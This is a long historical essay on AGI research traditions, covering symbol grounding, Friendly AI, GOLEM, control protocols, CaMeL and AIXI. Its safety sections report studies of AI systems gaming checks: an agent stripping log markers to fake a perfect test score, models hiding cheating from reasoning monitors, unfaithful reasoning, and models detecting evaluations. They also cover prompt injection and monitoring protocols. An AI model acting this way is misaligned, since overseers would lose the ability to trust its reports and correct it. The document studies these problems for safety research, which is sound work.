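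In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière raise an objection that applies to any theory of meaning as relations. Countless networks of statements are internally consistent, and something outside the network has to determine which of them is about our world. Wang would answer that experience does this. But when a person types "ravens are black" into NARS, the system relies on someone else's observation of ravens, so its connection with them is through human testimony. That connection is real, since most people know about uranium in the same way, but it means that NARS depends on beings whose words already have meaning.

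Wang's position is surprisingly compatible with language models, because if typed sentences count as experience, a large body of text should too. But he had a separate objection to deep learning. He and Xiang Li argued in 2016 that the networks learned a fixed function and then stopped learning.

NARS has outlasted many of its rivals. Wang has worked on it since the mid-1980s, according to Digital Futures' *Pei Wang*, and his *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2022 paper with Christian Hahm and Patrick Hammer on unifying perception and cognition. Hammer also built a faster version for practical use. Other researchers have used its logic on its own. *NALA* (2024) applies it to entity alignment, which means finding entries in two databases that refer to the same thing. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) compares it with OpenCog's probabilistic logic, which also requires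 an estimate of how common each kind of thing is. When that estimate is highly uncertain, the two often give similar results. But no version of NARS has acquired anything like the range of concepts that a language model learns from text, so the best evidence for Wang's view of symbolic experience comes from language models, an approach he did not favour.

### Numenta, prediction and movement

Harnad had built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle imagined himself following written rules for answering questions in Chinese. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he would not understand a word. In his 2004 book, *On Intelligence*, Hawkins agreed with Searle and concluded that behaviour was the wrong thing to copy. He thought the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, constantly predicts the next sensory input, and that understanding something largely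 means being able to predict it.

Numenta's model of this, *hierarchical temporal memory* or HTM, learns sequences. If it has to learn both A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, it can predict the right letter after "C" only if its representation of "C" depends on how the sequence began. HTM arranges simulated cells in columns. An input such as "C" always activates the same columns, but which cell fires in each column depends on what came before. A cell that has recognised the preceding pattern is primed, so it fires first and stops the other cells in its column from firing. If no cell is primed, the whole column fires, which marks the input as unexpected. In a typical simulation, each input activates 40 columns of 32 cells. With one active cell per column, the same "C" can have $32^{40}$ codes, or about $10^{60}$, which is more than enough to distinguish its contexts.

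In January 2016 Hawkins and Numenta's chief executive, Donna Dubinsky, classed deep networks among the simple neural networks, which they considered useful for finding patterns in large amounts of data but only loosely based on the brain. They expected a closer copy of the cortex to reach intelligence sooner. Later that year Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins compared HTM with an LSTM, then a standard deep learning network for sequences, at predicting demand for taxis in New York. The two were about equally accurate, but HTM adapted faster after the researchers changed the daily pattern partway through. This supported Numenta's claim about continuous learning, though only on a very small problem with a single number to predict.

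Numenta added movement to its theory around the same time. A fingertip touching a cup feels only a small curved patch, and what it feels next depends on where it moves. Numenta proposed in 2017 that each column of the cortex tracks the location of its input on the object, and so builds a model of the whole cup from many touches. This is close to grounding in Harnad's sense, with action added. The resemblance probably comes more from Numenta's and Harnad's shared interest in Searle and in perception than from any direct influence.

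Hawkins was right that a system can learn a great deal by predicting what comes next. Language models are the best evidence for this, but they don't use his primed cells, and almost everything they predict is text. By the early 2020s Numenta was using what it knew about sparse activity to make ordinary deep networks run faster. Work on the brain theory continued in the Thousand Brains Project, which became an independent nonprofit in 2025. Its open-source software, Monty, learns the shapes of objects by moving a sensor over them, but so far it has mostly worked with household objects in simulation.

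Numenta's followers never agreed about deep learning. When DeepMind released its multi-task network Gato in 2022, DeepMind researcher Nando de Freitas declared that "the game is over" in the search for AGI. In the forum thread *Google DeepMind claims they're close to achieving human-level AI*, one member replied that none of DeepMind's achievements involved understanding. Another posted some of Gato's wrong picture captions and suggested that the system should draw a picture from its own caption and compare it with the original. A defender of Gato answered that the captions were a range of sampled guesses. More presciently, this member was struck that a system trained only to imitate people seemed to pick up concepts and reasoning along the way.

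People were still starting threads about AGI on Numenta's forum in 2025. One from that August, about a score of 32.63% on a reasoning benchmark, had 43 views and no replies, while a 2022 thread on the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun had 77 replies. The community appears to be shrinking, though newer threads have had less time to attract readers.

### Vicarious and vision first

Dileep George was Hawkins's lead researcher at Numenta before he left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. Goertzel invited him to speak at the 2013 AGI conference in Beijing, where George said Vicarious planned to solve object recognition first, then move on to events in video, and then to the other aspects of intelligence. He considered vision the model case of how people process what they perceive.

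The press often called Vicarious a deep learning company, but it was trying to outperform deep learning with far less data. In October 2013 it announced that its software could read most text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. Six months later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported that a convolutional network could read the hardest category of Google's CAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy. Vicarious no longer led on accuracy, so its claim to need less data mattered more.

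The company supported that claim in *Science* in 2017. Its *recursive cortical network* explicitly models how outlines and surfaces produce an image. To read a CAPTCHA, it looks for the arrangement of letters that best explains the whole image, including where one letter hides part of another. This is close to the remedy that the Numenta forum member later proposed for Gato. The program solved 66.6% of Google's CAPTCHAs after learning from a handful of clean examples of each character. A convolutional network needed about 50,000 times as many training strings. When the researchers increased the space between letters by a quarter, which makes the puzzle easier for people, the convolutional network's accuracy fell to 7%.

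In the same year Vicarious answered DeepMind's Atari work with *schema networks*, which learn rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick. After training on Breakout, they could still play when the researchers moved the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen, while the deep network in the comparison did very badly. The test wasn't quite even, because the schema network received a list of the objects on the screen. Finding those objects is a large part of what Harnad said a grounded system has to do for itself.

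Outsiders disagreed about whether starting with vision made sense. One admirer argued in 2014 that vision was among the best-understood brain functions, so algorithms developed for it could later be extended to others. A critic dismissed Vicarious, DeepMind, OpenCog and Numenta as pursuing easy gains and said none of them could solve common vision problems.

The order turned out to be wrong, or at least unnecessary, because language models were writing essays and programs before any system understood video well, and most gained vision later. Vicarious turned to industrial robots. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought it for a reported $100 million, less than it had raised from investors, and George and part of the research team joined DeepMind. The finding about data efficiency has held up better than the plan. Deep networks learned to recognise far more kinds of things than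 Vicarious's program did, but mostly by training on far more pictures.

### Goals that lose their meaning

Grounding matters in a different way once a system has goals, because those goals are defined using concepts from its model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute asked what happens to a goal when those concepts disappear from the model. The example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom, and the unchanged goal would no longer determine which outcomes are better.

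One possible solution is to define the goal by the agent's inputs, as AIXI does with reward, because the inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the room, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate.

De Blanc instead proposed translating the goal. Each model has a table $T^x$ of where action $x$ leads from each state, and a table $A$ of what the agent observes there. The method looks for a map $\phi$ from the new model's states to the old model's, and a map $\phi^{-1}$ back again, so that either model can stand in for the other:

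$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1$$

Here 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and the same conditions apply in the opposite direction. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give roughly the right answer. The old utility function $U$ then gives each new state the value $U(\phi(\text{state}))$, averaged if the translation is uncertain.

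In the test case, an agent modelled a corridor as four locations, and its goal was to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovered that the corridor had five locations. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each new end with the same end in the old model, the new second location with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle location matched the old second and third about equally. The right-hand end therefore kept all the value, as one would hope.

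Suppose the goal in the example had instead been to stand in the third location. The translation gives the new fourth location a value of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. In the old corridor, the third location from the left was also the one next to the right-hand end, but in the new corridor these are different places. Matching the structure of the two models favours the position next to the end, but the designer's intention can't be determined from either model. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and admitted that it was impractical for large models.

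Later safety researchers took up the problem as *ontology identification*. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares of MIRI cited de Blanc and discussed how to specify a goal for a system whose model of the world will change. John Wentworth restated it in 2020 as the "pointers problem": people value things in their own models of the world, such as a friend's happiness, and a designer has to direct an AI to whatever those things correspond to in reality. A year later Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described an AI that guards a diamond and answers questions about it. Training on human answers might teach the AI to report what it knows or what a person watching the cameras would believe, and these answers would be the same until somebody fooled the cameras.

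This line of work runs parallel to Harnad's. De Blanc cites only Hutter's work on AIXI, so its documented ancestry is in another branch of the AGI community. Harnad also asked a different question, which was how a symbol comes to refer to anything at all. De Blanc's agent has no trouble acting in the corridor, and the question is whether its goal still refers to what its designer meant.

Researchers have made some progress on finding human concepts inside networks. In 2024 Anthropic researchers identified a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote. But the safety problem requires finding concepts like "what the user would want on reflection", which are harder to find than concepts people can already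 check.

### Language models and the octopus

The link from Harnad to the debate about language models is well documented. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who take their own problem directly from Harnad, retell Bender and Koller's main example. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns without knowing what any word refers to. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail when a message concerned objects it had never seen, such as a request for help building a coconut catapult.

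That prediction has failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out in 2023 that language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and they rewrote the example so that the islanders might never notice the change. This makes the argument harder to refute but removes its practical consequence, because if the octopus's advice always works, the only question left is whether its words mean anything.

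Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a language model's words can be grounded. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. The first four link a word to sensory images, to other words, to a database, or to the shared understanding of two speakers, but all four leave open how those things relate to the world. The fifth, and the kind that matters, is reference, such as the relation between "Paris" and the city.

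To show that sensory data isn't enough to ground symbols, they imagine a network trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings of everything that millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. It would connect words with sights and movements better than any language model, but it too would have only records of people's contact with the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference has two conditions. A state inside the model has to carry information about something in the world, and training has to have selected that state for doing so. Text can meet the first condition because people write about what they encounter. For example, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour words with the red, green and blue values that a screen uses for them, and it gave good values for words outside the examples. The second condition is needed because one can find some structural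 match between almost any two sets of things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training from human feedback can meet it, since rewarding accurate answers makes the model's success depend on how the world is.

This is the weakest step. Human raters reward answers that *seem* accurate to them, whether or not they are, which is the gap Christiano and colleagues described with the diamond. Training on results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, fits the account better. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Others reject the whole approach. Coelho Mollo and Millière revisited their argument in a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, and one reader objected that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. This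 misses their narrower point, because they had never claimed that language models understand anything. A second reader asked how their account would exclude an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide it to success. Perhaps it wouldn't, and a controller does represent temperature in a very thin sense.

Language models learn to write good Chinese without a first language, so symbols alone can teach the competent use of a language. Harnad's intuition to the contrary failed partly because a large collection of text contains far more about the world than a dictionary does. His dismissal of simply attaching a camera also looks too strong. Jack Merullo and colleagues took one network trained on images and another trained on text, and found that a simple linear map between them was often enough to produce accurate captions. But connecting the networks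 was easy because each had already been trained, and the image network had already learned to tell horses from mules, which Harnad said was most of the work.

In 1990, Harnad also proposed testing whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A model that takes only text as input fails this test because nobody can show it those things. Models that accept images now pass much of the test, and they combine names into statements without the special symbol system that Harnad thought necessary. This is a serious problem for his hybrid scheme, but not for his view that words need a connection with the senses.

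Harnad has kept that view. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprise him and suggests that language at such a scale has helpful regularities of its own, but he denies that the program understands. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols. Text-only experiments are unlikely to change anyone's mind. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) asked models to construct a meaning for an invented word, "kluben". By Wang's definition, a model that relates "kluben" sensibly to other words has begun to give it a meaning, while for Harnad it has only linked one ungrounded symbol to others.

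Robots may offer a better test. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if the model only passes commands to a separate controller. They think it can help when training rewards the whole system for successful actions, as in some recent robot models, because training then preserves internal states that track the objects the system handles. They also raise the possibility that such systems represent the world in categories unlike ours. That would make Harnad's problem easier but de Blanc's harder, because a machine's concepts could refer to real things without including the concepts people use to state their goals.

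## Plans to make AI safe through its architecture

De Blanc could translate his agent's goal because the utility function was a separate part of the program that he could locate. Early safety proposals in these communities mostly relied on this kind of design too. If people designed a mind part by part, they would know which part held its goals and could build safeguards around it.

A trained network has no such part. Any goals it learns are spread through billions of weights, in a form that nobody wrote and that can't simply be read off. Four proposals published between 2001 and 2015 varied widely in how much they depended on goals that people could read.

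### Yudkowsky's Friendly AI

The longest of the four, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), began as a small supplement to a paper on AI design. The first draft took Yudkowsky eight months and was more than twice as long as the paper. He announced it on a mailing list in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), and the finished version came out that June. Goertzel, then at Webmind, supplied a blurb calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

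The plan separates *supergoals*, which the AI values for their own sake, from *subgoals*, which it values only for what they lead to. Friendliness, roughly acting for the benefit of people, is the only supergoal. If event $E$ may lead to a desirable state $A$, then $E$ gets its value from $A$:

$$\text{value}(E) = P(A \mid E) \times \text{value}(A)$$

With $A$ worth 14.81 and an 83% chance that $E$ leads to it, $E$ is worth 12.29. If $A$ loses its value, so does $E$. An AI built this way would improve itself only because a more capable Friendly AI could do more for people. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to make self-improvement a second supergoal, even if they wanted the AI to spend most of its time on it, because self-improvement would then have value whether or not it helped anyone.

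A young AI may not understand why a habit is useful, so the programmers tell it, and it treats what they type as evidence. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI starts out 10% confident that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, curiosity leads to discoveries in 10,000, and the AI expects the programmers to say so in 9,000 of those. In the other 90,000, it expects them to say so by mistake in 9. Once they say it, the probability rises to 9,000/9,009, or 99.9%.

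Yudkowsky applied the same method to the supergoal itself. In one of his dialogues, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer objects, but the AI won't revise its goals because that would mean fewer copies. If the goal is instead to satisfy the programmer, the AI plans to rewire the programmer's brain. Yudkowsky proposed making the AI uncertain about what Friendliness is and having it treat the programmers' statements as evidence. He also proposed that the AI regard its own code and goals as the product of human intentions. It would then correct an error in them because nobody intended it, as a typist corrects "frqendly".

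Fifteen years later, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues expressed a similar idea mathematically. Their robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what it is, and learns about it from the person's actions. They built on economic theory and research into inferring goals from behaviour, so the technical work appears independent of Friendly AI. But Russell did know about Friendly AI, since he and Peter Norvig discuss it in the third edition of their textbook.

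Yudkowsky's plan requires less of the system than its diagrams suggest, since he cautioned that a box labelled "Goal B" might stand for a complex of memories and experiences instead of a single data structure. But he also wrote that the uncertain supergoal could be added to existing systems with "a declarative goal system", meaning one that stores its goals as explicit statements. A trained network has no such system. Like Yudkowsky's plan, training on human feedback treats people's judgements as evidence of what they want, but it changes the network's weights, and developers cannot look up the finished model's current estimate of the right goal.

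Researchers can sometimes work out a model's hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score models during training. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong, because it had learned that the programs gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, did not. This is encouraging, but the planted goal was fairly odd and left plenty of clues.

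Yudkowsky expected that he could arrange a mind in advance because of his theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), written for the book Goertzel was then calling *Real AI*. It describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. Its five levels are code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Concepts come from sensory experience, thoughts combine concepts, and deliberation strings thoughts together to solve problems. Yudkowsky dismissed the search for one underlying principle as "physics envy". He thought people could train neural networks on many problems, but that the networks were no substitute for a complete mind.

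That was a fair description of the networks of 2002, though later ones became far more general without anyone designing the upper levels. In Yudkowsky's scheme, too, programmers would write only the levels up to the senses, so the AI would have to learn the concept of Friendliness. Programmers might have found that concept nearly as hard to read as one in a trained network.

*Creating Friendly AI* included a safeguard against an AI that goes wrong and pretends to be Friendly. A "flight recorder" would log every input with exact timing on fully predictable hardware, so that programmers could reconstruct the AI's state at any moment. They could spend years looking for the moment it thought of hiding its intentions, and to escape detection the AI would have to fool tools that did not yet exist. Yudkowsky expected this to cost too much for most projects. The cheaper version was a component that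 summarises the AI's thoughts in readable language and writes them to a record the AI can't alter. This works only if the AI's wish to hide something is visible at the level being recorded, people can recognise it, and it is recorded before the AI can hide it.

Developers now have partial versions of both. They save copies of a network during training, but lack tools that can reliably read them. The steps that reasoning models write out are much like the recorder's output, although developers adopted this mainly because it improved the answers. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a second model reading these steps caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the actions. But two other results from that year show that Yudkowsky's conditions were the right ones to worry about. When the OpenAI researchers penalised the model for thoughts about cheating,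 it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

### GOLEM's fixed evaluator

GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture) requires less insight into what goes on inside the system. It is a design for an AI that can rewrite most of itself and still keep its original goals. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) supported the design with what he called an informal but careful argument. His earlier blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010), describes what looks like an early version. The post's title came from a Chinese friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to nag it about its original goals.

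The parent is the *goal evaluator*, a component outside the system that scores possible futures. Inside, a *searcher* looks for new programs, and a *predictor* estimates how likely each program is to lead to each future. A hard-wired *tester* checks predictors against records of the past. A fixed *metaprogram* then installs the program with the highest expected score:

$$P^{*} = \arg\max_{P} \sum_{W} p(W \mid P)\, G(W)$$

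Here $p(W \mid P)$ is the predicted probability that program $P$ leads to future $W$, and $G(W)$ is the evaluator's score for that future. Suppose the current program has a 0.8 probability of reaching a good future, scored 1, while a proposed replacement has a 0.95 probability if it leaves the evaluator intact. But the replacement has a 30% chance of disabling the evaluator first. Futures in which that happens score 0 in this example, because the original goals include preserving the architecture. The replacement's total is therefore 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.67, which is below 0.8, so the system keeps its current program.

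Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such a system would preserve its architecture, provided that the evaluator worked as intended and nobody interfered with the hardware. He got partway through a proof before more practical work distracted him. A reader, Tim Tyler, said that the first thing to prove was that the system wouldn't "wirehead" itself by finding a way to get a high score without doing the task. Goertzel replied that the system could do this only by changing the architecture or the evaluator, which the theorem would rule out.

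That reply is too hasty, because a system can also find futures that the evaluator mistakenly scores too highly. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025. It is a coding agent that edits its own program, but the language model inside it and the outside tests that score each new version are fixed. It raised its score on a standard set of software repairs from 20% to 50%. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have run tests. Their scoring program looked for special markers in the log. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem.

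Goertzel's evaluator is supposed to score predicted futures, not logs, so an accurate enough predictor would catch this trick. GOLEM depends most on accurate prediction. It doesn't require readable goals, and Goertzel meant it to work with many kinds of underlying AI, so in principle the program under evaluation could be a trained network. But developers predict how a new model will behave by testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, so good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

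Goertzel thought that preserving a fixed goal was probably the easier half of the problem, and that the other half was building an evaluator that could update the goal as the world changed while keeping its spirit. When another reader objected that inflexible goals lead to extinction in the long run, he tended to agree, and said that the arrangement only had to last while people gradually improved themselves too. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) made controlled change an alternative aim, in which the system preserves certain critical features as it develops.

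### Explicit goals and a good upbringing

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt tried to improve the odds of a Friendly AGI, which they did not think anyone could guarantee. Several of their nine recommendations are about society, such as finding better ways for people with opposing values to reach agreement online. The main architectural one is to give the system one or more stable "top goals", let it derive subgoals from them, and have those goals govern a significant share of what it does. They advised against copying human motivation, because people drop their goals, pursue conflicting ones and often misuse power.

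Goertzel and Pitt admitted that writing a goal into a system doesn't ensure that the system will pursue it, since other processes can override it. Their own software, OpenCog, was at an early stage. Its game characters had goals such as maintaining energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, but nobody had chosen these goals to promote friendliness. Goertzel and Pitt also suggested embedding each top goal in a network of related concepts, so that deleting the goal would not remove its influence. Trained neural networks already have this kind of redundancy, which is one reason their goals are hard to find.

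Companies now write down their models' top goals in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Anyone can read these documents, but a model's behaviour depends on what it learned from training, which may differ from the written goals.

Goertzel and Pitt also recommended building a community of AGIs that could inspect one another's minds and correct any member that went astray. They pointed out that this favours AGIs that store knowledge explicitly. The ideal was Cyc, a huge hand-written collection of logical statements, but most AGI researchers doubted that its method could produce advanced AGI. Goertzel and Pitt planned a translation system for OpenCog, called Psynese, but had not built it. Language models have made the idea of a community more practical, because they can check one another's work in ordinary English or program code. In 2023 Ryan Greenblatt,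 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested methods in which a weaker but trusted model looks for sabotage in a stronger model's code. The trusted model sees what the other model writes, but not its thoughts. As Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged, a community also still offers little protection against a member that suddenly becomes much more capable.

The fourth proposal relied on teaching the system well instead of on built-in guarantees. Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argued in *Safe Baby AGI* that nobody can prove a learning system safe when it makes mistakes and works in an unpredictable world. They also argued that any practical AGI will have to start out knowing very little, because programmers can't write in all the knowledge that even a child has. They called this starting point a "relatively harmless baby-like state" and thought that proper education was the best hope for safe AGI.

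This plan depends least on the architecture, and a network with random initial weights is certainly harmless. But language models are trained in the wrong order for it. Developers do most of their work on a model's conduct after it has read many accounts of fraud and deception, and by then it knows far more than a baby.

Education does matter, sometimes in ways the teacher doesn't expect. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of selected questions unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class. A model can apparently learn something about character from the reasons behind an action, as Bieger and colleagues' comparison with children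 would suggest. The experiment also shows how easily narrow training can make a model behave badly in other areas. Goertzel still favours the comparison with children, and one chapter of his debate with Shapira is titled "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting".

### Where Soar, ACT-R and Sigma put deep learning

Academics who built cognitive architectures mostly had a different purpose. John Anderson's ACT-R, at Carnegie Mellon University, models how people remember and solve problems, including their reaction times. Paul Rosenbloom, one of Soar's founders, later built Sigma on probabilistic graphs. In 2017 John Laird of Soar, Christian Lebiere of ACT-R and Rosenbloom published "A Standard Model of the Mind", which set out what their three systems had in common.

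In this model, a working memory connects perception and action with two long-term memories, one for facts and one for skills. Roughly every 50 milliseconds, the skill memory selects one act, which changes the contents of working memory. Reasoning and planning come from many such cycles, without a separate planning module. Laird and colleagues did not specify how the perception modules work internally, but expected the processing there to be mostly non-symbolic and to involve learning. Deep networks clearly fit this role. A network could recognise a cup and output a symbol with some numbers attached, and the rest of the mind would select a response.

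Rosenbloom wanted a closer connection, and at the 2016 AGI conference he, Abram Demski and Volkan Ustun extended Sigma's graphs to simple neural networks, though not yet to training them. Özkural (2018), in *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence*, also looked for a combination, and listed modularity and a cognitive architecture among the requirements for general AI. Özkural thought a monolithic system would probably not scale well, and that moving to modular networks could matter as much as the earlier move to deep ones. The main example of a modular network was Geoffrey Hinton's capsule networks, in which separate groups of units represent parts such as eyes and noses. Capsule networks never became widely used, and fairly uniform networks scaled extremely well.

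Laird and colleagues were describing humanlike minds, so language models don't refute their account, even though the models do far more than perception. James Kirk, Robert Wray, Peter Lindes and Laird later used one as a source of knowledge, connecting GPT-3 to a Soar agent that controlled a simulated robot tidying a kitchen. The language model generated possible goals for each object. The agent rejected those it couldn't interpret or carry out, asked for repairs and chose among the rest. It completed 77–94% of the task without supervision, and all of it when a person could approve or reject its choices. The chosen goals were explicit statements in Soar's memory, which is the kind of legibility sought in the early safety proposals. However, the agent can use only the part of the language model's knowledge that fits its own vocabulary.

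### Architecture around a language model

The opposite arrangement, with a language model at the centre, has become much more common. The model chooses what to do next, ordinary software carries out its commands, and files or databases hold what it needs to remember. Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao, Karthik Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths described this arrangement in "Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" (2023), drawing openly on Soar. They compared a language model to Soar's if-then rules. A rule replaces one string of symbols with another, while a language model extends a text $X$ with a continuation $Y$:

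$$X \rightarrow XY \quad \text{with probability } P(Y \mid X)$$

A traditional architecture needs a procedure for choosing among applicable rules, and a language agent likewise needs one for choosing among possible continuations. The paper describes a cycle in which the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. It also divides long-term memory into events, facts and skills. Goertzel and Pitt used a similar division in 2012, probably because both papers took theirs from psychology.

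The influence here is real but partly came after the fact. Voyager, a Minecraft agent that saved its skills as programs, already existed when Sumers and colleagues wrote, and they used it as one of their examples. Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 characters run by a language model, is another mixed case. Joon Sung Park and colleagues discussed earlier game characters built on Soar in their paper. Their characters recall memories by adding scores for recency, importance and relevance. ACT-R has long used a related formula, in which a memory's basic strength depends on the times $t_j$ since each use:

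$$B = \ln \sum_j t_j^{-0.5}$$

A fact used both 4 and 100 seconds ago has a sum of 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6, compared with 0.1 for a fact used only 100 seconds ago. Park's team used a simpler rule, in which recency fades by a fixed percentage per hour. Anderson's formula fits the statistics of human forgetting, while Park's team only needed believable characters.

Developers can read and understand everything in these agents outside the network, which helps with safety. They can log each command, restrict which files the agent may open and require a person's approval for risky steps. Sumers and colleagues warned that letting an agent rewrite its own skills or code is riskier than letting it store facts. The changes may introduce bugs or get around what the designers intended, a problem GOLEM was meant to solve.

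CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, protects against hidden instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email telling the agent to forward private files. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't issue commands. An interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the rules. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Its designers took their methods from computer security, not from the AGI communities, and the guarantee doesn't depend on either model's goals. It covers where data may go, so a model could still give the user bad advice.

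### Proofs about what a system does

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much broader guarantee in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024). Their approach has three parts: a *world model* that describes how actions affect the world, a *safety specification* that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof can be probabilistic, for example that

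$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{system}, \text{world model}) \leq 0.0001$$

The method's parts correspond fairly closely to GOLEM's, with the world model serving as the predictor and the specification as the goal evaluator. One large difference is that people could apply the method to a network they don't understand. The network would submit each plan with a proof that a small, trusted program can check, and a simpler controller would take over if the proof failed. Nobody would have to find the network's goals, because the guarantee is about its actions.

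The methods come mainly from software verification and control engineering, but some of the co-authors had ties to the AGI communities. Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the first AGI conference in 2008, arguing that advanced systems would tend to acquire resources and protect their goals. Yoshua Bengio gave the opening keynote at the 2014 conference. These links make some influence plausible, but they don't show that anyone took the three-part design from Goertzel.

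Bieger and colleagues' objection to guarantees applies here too, because we can learn little about the world from a proof about a model that leaves out something important. AI systems are now very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, so the world model and the specification are the harder parts. A proof that a bridge design can carry a given load is useful because engineers have good models of steel, but nobody has a comparable model of how a million people will react to an AI's advice. ARIA, a British government research agency, began a £59 million programme on this approach in 2024. Its proposed applications included balancing electricity grids, where engineers already have good models and can define failure fairly precisely.

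## AIXI theorists and the study of reward tampering

Yudkowsky's and Goertzel's safety plans began with a design for a mind, but Marcus Hutter and his students instead defined an ideal agent by a formula. They proved what they could about its behaviour, then asked what would go wrong if somebody built such an agent. Their most lasting answer was *reward tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the signal that measures its performance. Several of these theorists later worked at DeepMind, so they are the best case for testing whether ideas passed directly from the AGI conferences into present safety research.

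### AIXI and a measure of intelligence

AIXI deals with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, and it lives for $m$ cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for choosing the next action in one line:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

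The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be AIXI's environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on AIXI's actions to produce observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches both AIXI's past observations and rewards and the possible future being considered. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI assigns it a probability of 80%.

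The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of AIXI's life. The alternating maxima and sums work like a chess program's look-ahead. AIXI assumes it will take the best action on its own turns, and it averages over everything that might happen on the environment's turns. AIXI learns because experience contradicts more and more of the programs, which then drop out of the sum.

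Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to check infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Hutter offers it as a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at.

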